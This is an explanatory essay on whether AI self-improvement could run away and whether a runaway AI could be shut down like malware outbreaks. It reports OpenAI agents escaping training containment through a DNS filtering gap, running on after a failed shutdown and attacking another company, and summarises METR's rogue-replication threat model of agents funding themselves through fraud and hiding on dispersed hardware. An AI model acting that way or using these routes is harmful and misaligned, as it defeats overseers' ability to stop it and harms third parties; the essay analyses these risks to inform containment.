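A second set of evidence uses pretraining loss instead of benchmarks. Pretraining is the stage when a company trains a language model to predict text, before teaching it to follow instructions or reason, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. On 24 November, METR released *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026) with their colleague Tom Cunningham. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

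In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that causes more ordinary than an explosion could explain most of the sevenfold speedup. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use the computing power it had accumulated. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to do better.

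Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference in scores came from later training. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the recent sudden change in OpenAI's loss does not show up in two capability indexes. METR's tentative explanation, in a note of 5 December, is that models differ in how well they use extra output. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss curve therefore does not mean that the pace of AI progress changed sevenfold.

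Researchers could test whether AI can do the research without people by asking a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had not seen. This would be a more direct test than benchmarks or loss, which cannot establish whether AI has that ability.

Inventing better ways to train models is a large part of what Eth and Davidson's loop requires. METR's estimate could be right even if AI cannot yet do this, because AI can greatly speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people supply the most important ideas. Such a laboratory has not yet reached the point where the model begins, with AI doing everything.

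### Davidson and Naam

After METR's assessment, Davidson (2026) revisited the question in *Updates from METR report*, breaking the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the evidence strengthens all three, but by different amounts.

The first link changed Davidson's mind the most. Capability scores had risen by about two years' worth of normal progress, and the amount of useful research labour had grown much more than he would have expected from that rise. The third link seems a little stronger than he had thought, partly because some of the recent progress apparently came more easily than before. He changed his view only slightly on the second link, which is the one the dispute about computing power concerns. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training computing,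 which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. It does not test the moderate view that a shortage of computing would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that it "could still go either way".

The futurist Ramez Naam also accepts that AI is helping to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates from the data available in September that this feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks ideas are getting harder to find and companies must increase their resources exponentially to maintain their pace, so better AI may be doing little more than offsetting that difficulty. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and acknowledges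 that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam returned to the subject two weeks after METR's assessment, using evidence from OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a person would need. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied.

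Naam's data are a good reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks to full automation. They are weaker evidence of how much AI is speeding up research now. An agent that fails at most long tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are quick to spot and the tasks are easy to rerun. Full automation is harder because no person is left to catch the mistakes. Naam and Davidson also look at different companies. Naam says he made little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released enough, and he calls its redactions irresponsible.

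Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went much further than Davidson. They all expect that in 2027 there will be an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than the best human team without AI, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source. They acknowledge their surprise, since less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's work.

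There is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but only thin evidence that self-improvement would keep accelerating by itself. If a software intelligence explosion did happen, it would probably be quick. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

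### A loop with a budget

A worm spreads through machines whose owners did not agree to run it, whereas AI companies run the self-improvement loop on their own chips, with their own staff, and want it to work. According to a post quoted in the introduction to Naam's September essay, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described getting AI models to do AI research as the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell.

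Each round of self-improvement also depends on human decisions, while a worm spreads without waiting for any. Somebody has to assign the chips, approve the training run, examine the finished model and let it start work on the next one. A round can take months. Companies are also discussing in public how fast the loop should go. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which does not rule out self-improvement with human oversight.

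This changes what a defender would have to look for. The technician at the accounting firm could treat any program that copied itself between computers as an intruder. But a company deliberately gives a model that helps train its successor a login, a share of the chips and a deadline, so the model's access to those systems wouldn't by itself be a sign of an intrusion.

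## Could a runaway AI be shut down as malware outbreaks have been?

The accounting firm's technician can end an outbreak by switching off twelve desktops, cleaning each one and installing the patch before reconnecting it. Nobody can do that for the whole internet, where the infected machines belong to millions of people who mostly don't know they have a problem. Defenders have instead stopped worms from spreading or cut them off from whoever controlled them, but have often left much of the clean-up undone.

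### A ten-dollar kill switch

When the WannaCry worm started on a new machine in May 2017, it first tried to contact an unregistered web address and continued only if it got no response. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address for about $10 to track the infections, without knowing that this would affect the worm. Once the address began to respond, new copies of the worm shut themselves down.

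The usual explanation is that the worm's author wanted to hide it from researchers, who often run suspicious programs in a sandbox that answers every request. An answer from a site that doesn't exist therefore suggests that the worm is running in a sandbox.

The kill switch did not unlock files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it worked only on machines that could reach the web address the worm checked. Anyone who could edit the program could have removed the check and released the worm again. The kill switch is also a poor example of how to stop an AI. Researchers could disassemble WannaCry's code and see what the check did, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a language model to find a condition that makes it stop.

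### Fifty thousand addresses a day

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw it used. It built a botnet, a collection of infected machines that take orders from one controller. Defenders had learned to block the few fixed internet domains through which such orders usually came. Conficker's author therefore had each machine calculate a new list of 250 domains every day and look there for instructions. Defenders had to block all 250 because the author could send orders by registering any one of them.

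The security firm FireEye had tried the same defence against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, and kept its controllers out for about two weeks, until the firm could no longer afford to register the domains. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the bodies that administer domain names shared the work against Conficker. Route Fifty (2011) reported that the US government contributed little.

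The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domains a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block them. The longer list also made each domain less useful to the author, because each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000. A single domain that the defenders missed would have reached about 1% of the machines that day, whereas with the old list it could have reached nearly all of them. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, and some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 domains were a decoy.

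The blocking mostly worked, although mistakes in March 2009 let the author move nearly a million machines to the new version. In April the botnet installed a program that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software. Some experts had feared that it would attack the internet itself, but it never did. The group couldn't be sure it had prevented such an attack, since nobody knew what the author had planned.

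### Six years later

Blocking the domains stopped the infected machines from receiving orders but didn't remove the worm. A year after Conficker's release, its first two versions remained on between 5 and 13 million computers, and the working group considered the clean-up its biggest failure.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked Conficker infections until September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected then, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet years before. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn infected customers, but the centres made no visible difference. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others caught the worm again soon after removing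 it. Nearly seven years after the outbreak began, DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* still put the number of infected addresses above 700,000.

### A large model outside its developer

If somebody stole the weights of a leading AI model, or the model copied them out itself, running the copy would take far more memory than running Conficker, which could run on an old office computer. GLM-5.2 would fill at least five of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that the Toronto worm used. Most such chips are in data centres, where the owner can cut off a customer or switch off the power. But the owner would have difficulty knowing which customer to cut off, because a model that pays its bills looks much like any other customer.

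METR examined this case in 2024, when models were much less capable, in an analysis of "rogue replication". It found no decisive barrier to a large population of AI agents supporting themselves. They could earn money through email fraud, use shell companies to get around identity checks, or buy ordinary gaming GPUs. They could then divide the hardware among many small, hidden sites. After consulting experts, METR concluded that agents could probably hide most of these sites if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous. Palisade's later experiments showed that agents can install a working model on a server they have broken into, but did not test whether they could support themselves financially or stay hidden.

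In 2025, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considered three options that the United States could in theory use, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. It could explode a nuclear weapon high above the earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or send specialised AI to fight the rogue one. RAND found none of them reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), and the nuclear option could provoke retaliation in kind. Interfering with the protocols that connect networks might disconnect large areas, but according to 112.ua, the internet has so many cables and spare routes that a complete shutdown may be practically impossible. Even if it succeeded, a shutdown would leave the AI running on any machine that still had power. It would also deprive defenders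 of their own communications, as happened to the sites that disconnected during the Morris outbreak.

METR asked whether the authorities could find the hardware, while Vermeer considered a later stage, when the AI had already spread worldwide, and deliberately left out more local measures. His results therefore don't show that seizing servers or closing rented accounts would fail. These measures work best early, when the model is still in a few places, and they require somebody to know what to look for.

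Shutting down a runaway AI could take time. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. RAND didn't tell them until the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

### A small model on cheap devices

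A small open-weight model does not need a data centre. The Toronto researchers, quoted by Clark, wrote that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to stop their worm from spreading.

Mozi, a botnet without AI, is difficult to shut down because the routers, video recorders and other cheap devices it infects pass orders and copies of the program to one another. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that replaced the malware with a program that did nothing. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Nobody appeared to be maintaining Mozi, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022.

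Half of the individual infections ended within about ten and a half hours, and the average infection lasted two days, but by then many of the devices had infected others. A slower worm might not infect other devices in time. Suppose an AI-driven worm copies itself just fast enough to double every three days if it never loses a device. If each copy lasted two days on average, a copy would produce only about 0.47 new copies in that time, and the worm would die out. To keep spreading, the worm would have to copy itself more than twice as fast or stay on each device for longer.

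A runaway AI might well stay longer on ordinary computers. To cancel out a three-day doubling time, people would have to remove it about 180 times faster than the median rate at which they removed Conficker.

Mozi also had something like a centre. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 devices that stayed active throughout their measurements, and 71% of the others had listed at least one of them as a contact. Removing the most connected devices might therefore disrupt the network, though the researchers did not try it.

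An AI-driven worm on such devices would also run slowly. In Anthropic's experiment, fifteen television boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, 12,500 boxes would produce about 325 tokens a second, roughly enough to serve a handful of chatbot users. Five million boxes, about as many machines as Conficker infected, would produce 130,000 tokens a second, but each group of fifteen would still take just as long to generate a plan. Defenders would have time to patch devices and change passwords if the owners cooperated, but owners of computers infected with Conficker often didn't.

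### Can anyone unplug a superintelligence?

People who think nobody could switch off a superintelligence often compare it to a computer virus. Once a virus has spread, shutting down one infected computer does little to stop it, and an AI model is also a set of files that can be copied.

The history of malware supports only part of this argument. Nobody removed every copy of Conficker, but the working group made most of them useless by cutting them off from their author. Many copies then survived because they did little harm. Asghari and colleagues suggest that internet providers may have seen little reason to spend money cleaning up a botnet that was no longer a threat. An AI that was still doing damage would give people a much stronger reason to act.

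A runaway AI would be harder to shut down than a malware outbreak. An AI agent that makes its own plans doesn't need orders, so cutting it off from its owner would not make it harmless. A single leftover copy of a superintelligence might also be enough to restart the outbreak, whereas the world could tolerate a million leftover copies of the Conficker worm.

The comparison with malware is weakest for large models. A copy on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it, so defenders don't have to find every copy if they can control enough of the hardware that can run the model. The comparison works best for a capable model that fits on common devices and has already spread to many of them, and it will apply to more models if small ones keep catching up with large ones. It does not apply to a model that is still inside its developer's data centres, where the company can shut down every machine.

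### Eleven days in September

OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop its own models, though not always smoothly. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, its first pause for safety reasons. According to Fortune (2026), the company had decided that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its safety policy. The policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level of risk while it worked out further protections.

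The second followed an escape on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

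OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI had already improved its security after the Hugging Face incident, but Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements had not been enough.

In July OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents were attacking another company. In September it noticed within minutes but could not stop the model promptly.

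### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It is one of the safeguards collected in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. Each time a job requests more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from a temporary store of recent permissions.

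The software also refuses every request if Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it. In September, by contrast, a failed shutdown left the model running. The new arrangement is safer, but one fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. Staff might then be tempted to switch off the safeguard, as the ARPANET's engineers did with their hardware check.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the system has to stop.

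| Process | Pace | In 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer in its first minute | Doubles every 8.5 seconds | Grows about 17-fold |
| Knight Capital's faulty orders | About $10 million lost a minute | About $6 million lost |
| Copying 119 gigabytes of weights at 10 gigabits a second | 95 seconds | More than a third copied |
| Palisade's agents | One copy in 30 to 60 minutes | 1–2% of the time needed for a copy |
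| AI software improving quickly | Doubles in a month | About 1/74,000 of the doubling time |

The delay hardly matters for self-improvement, even if software efficiency doubles every month. It matters more for a single harmful act, because an agent can delete a file or send a stolen password in far less than 35 seconds. Refusing the model's requests would also not, by itself, stop a program the agent had already started on another machine.

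Most of the delay comes before anyone gives the order. Fortune reports that, under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, the monitoring tools may take up to 30 minutes to alert staff after detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the 35 seconds allowed for the shutdown itself make up about 1% of the total. The new safeguards remove the human decision in one case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now runs without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has got online.

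All these times apply only if the monitor detects the problem. The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reveal what the model is trying to do. OpenAI has brought in outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to check its safeguards and monitoring, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Deciding to stop a training run is harder when nothing has visibly gone wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Staff would then have to justify continuing a run, instead of having to justify stopping it after an alarm. OpenAI calls the full version of this proposal an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

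Safety measures also add expense and delay. The monitoring alone adds about 20% to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If software efficiency doubles every six months, an 11-day pause is about 6% of the time it takes to double, but if it doubles every month, the same pause is more than a third. A company that pauses alone therefore falls further behind when progress is fastest, which is also when a pause might matter most.

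If one AI company pauses, its rivals may not. In August Anthropic argued that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement, reproduced by Clark, describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

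OpenAI has said that pausing was a competitive disadvantage, and it argues that common rules would make the decision to pause easier because each company would know what its rivals had to do. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal does not yet specify the threshold for the first check or how a company would pass it.

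## Why do some hold that ordinary security engineering is enough?

OpenAI responded to its agents' escapes with a stop switch, closer monitoring and a training network with no internet connection. Engineers have used versions of all three for decades. Some security specialists think every other safeguard needed against a dangerous AI is also an established one. They argue that AI agents are software, that people know how to contain software, and that disasters happen when somebody neglects to do it. This is the sufficiency claim. Its supporters disagree a good deal about how capable AI will become.

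### "There are no new problems here"

In December 2020, Miles Fidelman described a nightmare scenario on the mailing list of NANOG, an association of North American network operators. He imagined software that looks for vulnerabilities combined with software that adds computers when demand rises. If such a system ran short of computing power, it might break into other people's machines and add them to its own, and nothing would limit its demand.

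Mel Beckman (2020), in *The Real AI Threat?*, replied that this kind of automation was nothing new, that it could lead to disaster only if an incompetent engineer failed to design in the safeguards, and that general AI was science fiction. Fidelman didn't much mind whether people called the problem AI fighting for survival or bad engineering. He expected it to kill people sooner than the fictional kinds of AI would.

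Tom Kranz agrees with Beckman in *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI*, a reply to a 2024 series by the security company Trend Micro. He writes that "there is no such thing as rogue AI", only tools that attackers or defenders can use. AI makes attacks faster and easier to scale, but attackers still rely on poor authentication, poor monitoring and poor code. His remedy is to "do the basics better".

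Both men underrated the technology. Beckman wrote that machine learning had to be designed for specific tasks, and Kranz called current AI systems "authoritative statistics engines". Yet OpenAI's agents organised a break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody had designed them to do. The conclusion doesn't depend on a low opinion of AI, though, because a sound barrier will contain a program whether or not the program can think.

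Several security firms read the Hugging Face incident this way. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, describes "a model doing exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated". That stretches the word "told", since nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. CovertSwarm states its view in the title *The OpenAI agent didn’t “go rogue”. The containment failed*. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* gives the most useful advice of the three. It recommends designing containment on the assumption that a model's own restraint may fail, which engineers can do without settling whether the agents went rogue.

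The most developed case is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. The usual fear is that growing capability gives AI systems more and more power, which then leads to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent AI systems from gaining this power, so they work on alignment, hoping that a very powerful AI would not try to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep power away from AI systems, however capable they become.

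Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can do much to prevent misuse. A model used to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal passwords, because the difference depends on what the user does with the email. Far more information about the user would help, but giving it to the model would break the principle of least privilege and create a new store of personal data for someone to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on defences in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. They expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI.

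In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and exclude military AI. They reject fast takeoff scenarios, so they see no need to plan for them. Anyone who uses their argument against the danger of a takeoff has to show that it still holds when AI improves very quickly.

### What an AI can reach

An AI can affect the world only through the accounts, tools and connections it has. People can limit the harm it does by restricting these, even without knowing its goals or how intelligent it is.

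Suppose the accounting firm lets an agent run the payroll, which comes to $50,000 a month. The bank accepts one payroll run a month from that account and refuses anything above $55,000. A malicious agent could then steal at most $55,000 a month through the account, however intelligent it is, because the bank enforces the limit on its own computer, which the agent can't access. If the bank also holds each payment for a day while the bookkeeper checks the list, the firm may lose nothing.

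Narayanan and Kapoor collect many such controls from older fields of engineering. A circuit breaker stops a process that crosses a preset threshold, as the futures exchange's pause did in the flash crash. A fail-safe puts a broken system into a harmless state. Designers can also make actions reversible, like the bank's one-day hold. None of these controls requires a person to approve everything the AI does. They think such a requirement would lead the person to approve actions without really checking them, or make the product lose out to a less safe one. When parts of a job are too fast for people, as in nuclear reactor control, engineers already build narrow automatic tools for those parts and leave people in charge of the whole.

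Staged release adds a test before each increase in access. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

Rohlf argues that even letting a model run whatever code it writes is "perfectly safe" with the right isolation. Browsers already isolate the code in web pages, and phones isolate one app from another. He thinks engineers understand how to secure agents, except against prompt injection. He also warns that an AI can study its own sandbox from the inside, more closely than it can usually examine a distant system. The September 2026 escape supports that warning, since the agent got out by finding a gap in the filter around it.

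If the access argument is sound, it supports the sufficiency claim whether or not the route claim is true. It has no bearing on the growth claim.

The usual reply is that useful agents get broad access. An agent that can only read the calendar is of little use to an accounting firm. The firm gives it access to email because staff send questions about their pay there, and to the file server because some answers are in old files. Least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its task needs, allows all of this because the task has grown. The rule gives the least protection in the case that matters most for a takeoff, because an agent whose task is to build a better model needs chips, code and perhaps the weights of the current model.

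Recorded Future accepts that some agents need higher permissions and recommends approval gates or extra monitoring for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that handing AI larger tasks "end-to-end" will be "an ever-present temptation". They expect the risks to restrain people, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", and they want regulation to reinforce that restraint.

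Their evidence comes partly from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies had less to lose, and regulators were slow to act, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. If an AI agent emptied a payroll account, the harm would be easy to trace, as with a car crash. The harm from an agent that does poor safety research on its successor might be harder to trace, as with recommendation algorithms, and people could take years to connect it to its cause.

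Rapid AI progress is a problem for staged release. If software efficiency doubled every month, a model that passed a year of trials would be 12 doublings out of date, and its good record would be weak evidence about its successors. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people should then keep using the tested model. They expect high-stakes uses of AI to develop slowly because each step has to be safe, which is partly why self-driving cars took over two decades to develop.

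That answer works for products but not for work inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, so the pace of research matters less. The Hugging Face attack is a counterexample because it happened during testing and came mainly from a prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also argues that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. It accepts that many of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend may be right, but for different reasons.

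Much of this dispute depends on whether "enough" means enough if everyone applied security engineering fully, or enough as people will really apply it. Beckman and Kranz make a good case for the first claim but almost none for the second. By Kranz's own account, organisations have failed at the same basics for more than four decades. And if only incompetent engineering can lead to disaster, as Beckman says, the record of 2026 suggests that one of the world's leading AI companies was not competent enough. A takeoff would test the safeguards in place at the time, and any that were planned but not yet installed would not help.

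The threat of arrest deters many human attackers, but Rohlf doubts that it would deter an AI agent. "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers", he writes. He concludes that security has relied too heavily on law enforcement and needs to make attacks harder instead.

### Software with nothing to find

Some programmers disagree with the common view that computer security is an arms race that the cleverer side wins. They argue that if a program has no exploitable flaw, an attacker can't find one, however intelligent it is. The defender has to get the program right only once, and it then stays right until somebody changes it.

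Formal verification, the technique for getting software right, means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A tester might try a thousand file names on the accounting firm's file-sharing program without trying one long enough to expose its flaw. A proof would have to show that no file name, of any length, can make the program write outside the space set aside for the name. The proof would fail at the flaw until the programmers added the missing length check. Likewise, a proof that CrowdStrike's software never reads past the end of its list would have had to cover the case that the company's tests missed in 2024.

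Narayanan and Kapoor list formal verification as one of their controls and report that developers now use it to check AI-written code. If AI can easily produce the proofs it requires, verification could spread well beyond the small programs where people have mostly used it.

In an online debate about AI risk in the early 2010s, one programmer thought the period in which an AI could take over the world's computers was already ending. The programmer expected it to be over within 10 to 15 years, because by then operating systems would have mathematical proofs for at least their security-critical parts. Those 10 to 15 years have almost passed.

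The reason given for the forecast turned out to be wrong. Verified systems exist, but most people don't use them. Halstead and Righetti report that in early 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos also wrote an exploit that took full control of FreeBSD machines over the network, without a password or any action by the user. FreeBSD runs on only a small share of servers, but verified software was supposed to have ended this kind of attack.

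The forecast was more accurate about how hard such attacks would become for people to carry out. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to sort 287 flaws that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2026 before a patch existed. In this preliminary analysis, the large majority fell short of what a fast worm requires. Many required the victim to open a file or visit a website, and others provided only one step in a longer attack. The few that came close included flaws used in attacks on phones and messaging apps, and commercial spyware companies developed almost all of those attacks. Prices also suggest that attacks have become harder. One broker's highest published offer for an exploit rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million, which many experts attribute to better-protected products.

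Ordinary engineering made mass takeover of computers rare for a while without proofs that the software was secure, but that protection weakens once a model can write the exploits. A proof would not weaken in this way, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or budget.

If software without exploitable flaws became universal, much of the route claim would be false, because a dangerous AI would have no unpatched flaws to use. The sufficiency claim would gain support only against an AI that has to break in. Formal verification also covers only the properties someone thought to specify. A perfectly verified payroll program would still pay a fake employee added by the bookkeeper, and it would still accept a stolen password. People would also have to replace their old software, and some machines were still infected with Conficker six years after its release even though a free patch was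 available.

### The same AI on both sides

A third argument is that software will keep having flaws and AI will find them, but defenders can use the same AI to find them first, by checking their own code before they release it. In 2024, Rohlf expected AI to help defenders significantly and attackers only marginally.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan support this view with history. Programs called fuzzers feed huge numbers of odd inputs to other software until something breaks. In that sense, machines have been "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities for years, and anyone could download the tools. Fuzzers still became mainly a defensive technology, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Bringing worms under control did not require restricting access to computers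 either. Companies patched better, paid people to report flaws, and tested their software automatically.

Some early results with AI fit this pattern. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws. Fourteen were of high severity, equal to about a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla had fixed in the previous year. Halstead and Righetti report that the same model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to write exploits for the Firefox flaws, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them is close to ideal for defenders. But a few months later, Anthropic set Mythos the same exploit-writing task, and it produced 181 working exploits.

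If the argument about defenders is sound, it shows that they can close ordinary flaws in time. That premise is needed to get from the claim that an AI would attack through such flaws to the conclusion that ordinary security engineering is enough.

Finding a flaw does not protect a machine until its owner installs the patch. Once a patch is released, attackers can also locate the flaw by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. Halstead and Righetti think AI will speed up installing patches less than any other step. Installation depends more on policy, and on people like the accounting firm's technician.

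Faster exploits make a big difference to people who patch quickly. In 2021, when attackers were already exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, owners patched 80% of the servers within ten days and more than 92% within 23. Human researchers took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit, according to a 2017 study cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). An attacker who took that long after the Exchange patch came out would have found roughly one server in twelve still unpatched. In a test on 21 recent Windows flaws, Mythos wrote exploits for 18, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. An attacker that fast would have found nearly every Exchange server still unpatched.

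Slow patchers lose less to AI because they had less protection to begin with. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users had installed a patch after about 100 days. At a steady rate, about 86% of their machines would still have been open to even the human attacker, who needed three weeks. AI mostly removes the advantage of patching promptly. The accounting firm's technician, who installs Tuesday's patch on Friday, would have been well ahead of the human attacker but is now days behind.

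Attackers outside the laboratory have become faster too. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites a public tracker that now puts the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack at under a day. That average includes only flaws that attackers used, so it overstates the danger from a typical flaw, but it is still worrying for anyone who needs three days to install a patch.

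Anthropic seems to have shared the worry. An accidentally leaked draft announcement, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, warned that Mythos foreshadowed models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more hopeful. It argues that AI gives defenders powerful tools, provided they also have trusted access to the models, a quick way to decide which flaws matter most and an effective process for fixing them.

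Defenders' prospects improve over a longer period, because developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release a program, and the safer version gradually replaces the old one. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti think defenders could start to benefit 6 to 12 months after a new AI tool appears. They expect the risk of worms to rise in the first weeks and months and consider the later effect unclear. That effect depends partly on whether AI keeps finding new flaws in software that people have already checked, and partly on whether attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, in which case each fix removes a flaw that an attacker could have used.

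In a takeoff, however, a new and better tool might appear before the benefits of the last one arrived. Defenders who need 6 to 12 months to catch up would then spend most of their time in the dangerous early period after each new tool appears.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. But they concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and this affects their wider case. A hospital that takes years to start using AI well will also take years to defend itself with AI, while criminals can attack it with the latest model straight away.

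### What the experts expected

Halstead and Righetti tried to quantify the effect by surveying cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents.

They asked what would happen in 2026 if AI made "elite exploits" widely available, meaning exploits as powerful as the leaked ones behind WannaCry and NotPetya. They supposed that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone with AI, could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort, and that anyone could download the AI, which had no safeguards. They compared this scenario with one in which AI made no further progress.

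| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
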